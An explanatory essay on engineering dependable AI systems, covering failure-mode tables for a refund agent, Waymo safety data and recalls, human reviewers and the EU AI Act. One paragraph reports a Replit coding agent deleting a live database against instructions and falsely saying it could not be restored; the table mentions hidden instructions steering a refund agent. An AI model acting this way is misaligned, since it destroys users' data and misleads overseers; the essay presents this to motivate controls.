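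Pan and colleagues write that evidence of a system's dependability expires when the model, the documents it retrieves or its tools change. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing even though no single component has obviously broken.

### Limiting the harm

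Engineers in other fields often work with components that fail. They estimate how the components will fail, design the system so that those failures do little damage, and monitor it for failures they didn't predict. Pan and colleagues adapt these methods to AI in a programme published in September 2026.

The developer first defines failure, which should include unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results. For example, an agent that pays the right refund after reading another customer's file has failed. It counts as a success when an agent recognises a case it cannot settle and passes it to a person. The developer also writes down the operating envelope, which covers the intended users, inputs, tools and conditions, including likely changes and attacks.

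The next step is to make a table of failure modes, listing each one's likely causes, the signs that would reveal it and the controls that would prevent or contain it. Pan and colleagues look for failures at four levels: a component may give a wrong answer, an agent may skip a check or retry endlessly, an agent may exceed its authority, or several agents may pass an error along.

They recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as you would for a junior employee and limiting its permissions as you would for an untrusted computer account. Instructions can guide the agent, but separate software that it cannot switch off should control which actions are carried out.

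A simple measure of risk shows why such limits can matter more than accuracy:

risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity

Suppose an agent pays the wrong refund once in 100 requests, with an average loss of $150. That costs an average of $1.50 per request. Suppose it also misplaces a decimal point once in 100,000 requests and pays out $1 million. This rare error costs an average of $10 per request, far more than the ordinary errors. If the payment software blocks any refund above $500, the rare error costs at most half a cent per request, without any improvement in the model.

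For an airline's refund agent, part of the table might look like this:

| Failure | Likely cause | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a valid request | Unusual wording | Different answers when testers reword old requests | Appeal to a person |
| Pays too much | Arithmetic or reading error | Refund exceeds the fare | Payment software enforces the fare as a maximum |
| Applies an old policy | Outdated document in the search index | Reply cites a replaced rule | Only the current policy is searchable |
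| Pays twice | Agent retries after a timeout | Two payments for one booking | One refund per booking |
| Pays an impostor | Instructions hidden in a message | Request for a new account number | Refunds go only to the original card |

The payment limits don't depend on the model, so ordinary software testing is enough to check them. Wrongful refusals are harder to contain, because no simple rule separates them from correct ones. If such a rule existed, the airline could use it instead of the agent.

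Before launch, testers should concentrate on conditions in which failures are likely or severe, because random tests may rarely include those conditions. They can increase the number of runs, feed in damaged or hostile inputs, or make tools fail. This finds weaknesses faster, but the failure rate in such tests is not the rate in ordinary use. To estimate the rate in ordinary use from the test results, the developer would have to know how often each condition occurs.

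After launch, the developer records failures, repairs their causes and checks whether they become rarer. This requires a record of how much the system ran. Pan and colleagues illustrate the point with 479 disengagements, occasions when a car under test left automatic mode, on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
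| Waymo | 224 | 0.83 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.20 |
| Zoox | 58 | 5.93 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.25 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month, while Waymo's fell by about 2%, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger because they don't include cases in which a car did something hazardous and nobody took over.

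Hardly any comparable records exist for AI agents. Collections of incidents list failures but don't count the tasks that succeeded, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the controls they recommend still haven't been measured for their effect on agents in real use.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit, running without such controls, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told it not to change anything without permission. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate live databases from those used in development. Unlike Lemkin's instruction, this separation protects live data even if the agent is disobedient or confused, because the agent has no access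 to that data.

### Driverless cars on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
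| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These counts include crashes that other road users caused. The published percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even with so few crashes. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval for Waymo's count is just under nine crashes, which is still 85% below the human figure.

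Waymo did the analysis itself, but the company must report its crashes to the federal regulator, it publishes the underlying data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers.

Some of the comparison depends on adjustments. The police never hear of many minor crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo did not adjust the human rates of airbag deployments or serious injuries.

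The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. An attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat, but the mileage of such drivers is unknown. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses this by comparing its taxis with recent car models driven by people. The taxis had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

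Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. None of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Staff can send a car information remotely when it meets a confusing situation, so the figures measure the software together with its human support.

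Waymo has still driven too few miles for a comparison based on deaths alone. Its total is now almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that distance would be enough only if nobody had died, and only for a comparison with the national average. The figures also combine many software releases, so they don't measure how safe the current one is.

None of these limits seems large enough to cancel a difference of around 80%. The data are the strongest counterexample to the view that deep learning cannot be part of a dependable system. But they don't show that the networks in the cars are reliable on their own, because maps, several kinds of sensor, remote staff and a restricted area of operation all contribute, and the public figures do not separate their effects.

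The data also measure how often harm occurs, which does not show whether anyone can predict the next failure. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars. Other drivers may have caused many of them, but Waymo's data do not assign fault.

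### New roads and incomplete repairs

Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. They began carrying passengers there in 2025. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three of the cars drove into an active construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The state called the cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from all its freeways until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

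Waymo had known about the problem for months. Similar incidents had happened on 18 May, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall over cars that had driven past signs closing a ramp. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California banned Waymo from freeways despite these earlier corrections. On 30 November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

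A second repair also seems to have been incomplete. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because they could stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drive past it. The company said it had updated the software in every affected car in November. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update, and that the federal regulator is investigating whether the update was adequate.

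The update clearly didn't eliminate the fault, but it may have made it less frequent. Waymo's fleet has grown, and if its cars met many more school buses after the update than before, the rate of incidents per bus could have fallen even though the number of incidents rose.

Three cars entered a construction zone on the same day, which also illustrates how a fleet differs from a population of human drivers. People make mistakes for many separate reasons, while cars with the same software can repeat one mistake wherever the same situation occurs. A software update reaches the whole fleet just as quickly, whether it fixes a fault or introduces one.

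Regulators and the company responded by narrowing the cars' operating envelope. They kept the cars on city streets, where the evidence of safety was good, and took them off roads where it was not, without waiting for a serious accident. But the incidents show that safety data from one envelope do not carry over to another, even for the same car.

### People as reviewers

Developers often propose a human reviewer as the last safeguard. The best evidence for this approach comes from a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening in Sweden with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score, then one radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with high scores, so a person still looked at every image.

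In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues report that screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the group with AI support and 73.8% in the group without it, and that false alarms were no more common with AI. The remaining cancers appeared between screenings. Interim results had shown that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

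The higher detection rate may overstate the benefit, because screening also finds slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better measure of what screening missed. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. In this programme, radiologists supported by AI did about as well as two radiologists without it, and possibly better, with much less work.

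Other experiments show how review can fail. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

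The two results are compatible. The Swedish trial measured outcomes across all patients, and the software was usually right. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when software is wrong, which is when a reviewer is supposed to catch the error. Combining software with human reviewers can improve average results even if the reviewers miss many of the software's errors.

Adding a person doesn't always improve average performance either. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better.

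Reviewing is especially hard when errors are rare. If an airline's refund agent is right 99% of the time, a clerk who checks 500 of its decisions a day will see about five mistakes. A clerk who approves everything without reading will also be right 99% of the time, so the airline can't tell from a clerk's accuracy whether the clerk is checking anything. Airport security has a similar problem, so some X-ray scanners occasionally insert an artificial image of a weapon to test whether staff notice it. The airline could likewise mix known errors into its clerks' queue.

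Pan and colleagues suggest focusing review on cases that are uncertain or could do serious harm. The Swedish arrangement did this by giving the riskiest images a second reader. This approach depends on a score that can separate risky cases from safe ones, and errors the system makes with confidence will get the least attention. Until an agent has a record in real use, Pan and colleagues would limit it to tasks where a person confirms the result, and keep a separate check on any irreversible action.

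### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these engineering practices into legal duties. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the law lists backups as one way to achieve this. They must also resist attacks such as adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

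Article 14 also requires human oversight. Providers must enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which is a weaker requirement than showing that those people catch its errors.

These duties do not yet apply. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amendment postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for eight categories of stand-alone systems. The date is August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. The amendment left the duties for the eight categories unchanged. Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only gives the EU more time. An airline's refund agent would normally fall outside the high-risk categories, so Article 15 would not apply to it.

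It is also unclear whether developers can meet such laws at all. In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) treat computability as a precondition for trustworthiness. In their strict sense, a trustworthy system gives verifiably correct results, which digital computers cannot guarantee for some problems posed in real numbers (Type 1 failure). They infer that developers using digital hardware may be unable to satisfy requirements such as transparency and a right to explanation.

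It is doubtful that a limit on correctness implies a limit on explanation. Suppose a bank approves every applicant who earns at least €30,000 a year. If incomes could be any real number, the approved and rejected classes would touch at €30,000, and no algorithm could classify every applicant correctly. Yet the bank could still explain its rule in a sentence. And since people state incomes in euros and cents, a program can apply the rule without error.

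Boche and colleagues accept that less strict notions of trustworthiness are easier to put into practice, and Article 15 uses a notion of this kind. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which allows for some errors, and as much resilience as possible, which need not be resilience to everything. The theorems therefore do not make the article impossible to obey.

A more practical difficulty is that Article 15 sets no failure rate for any job, and a developer needs one to plan a test. If no failures occur, 3,000 trials are enough to support a limit of one failure in a thousand, but a limit of one in a million takes three million trials.
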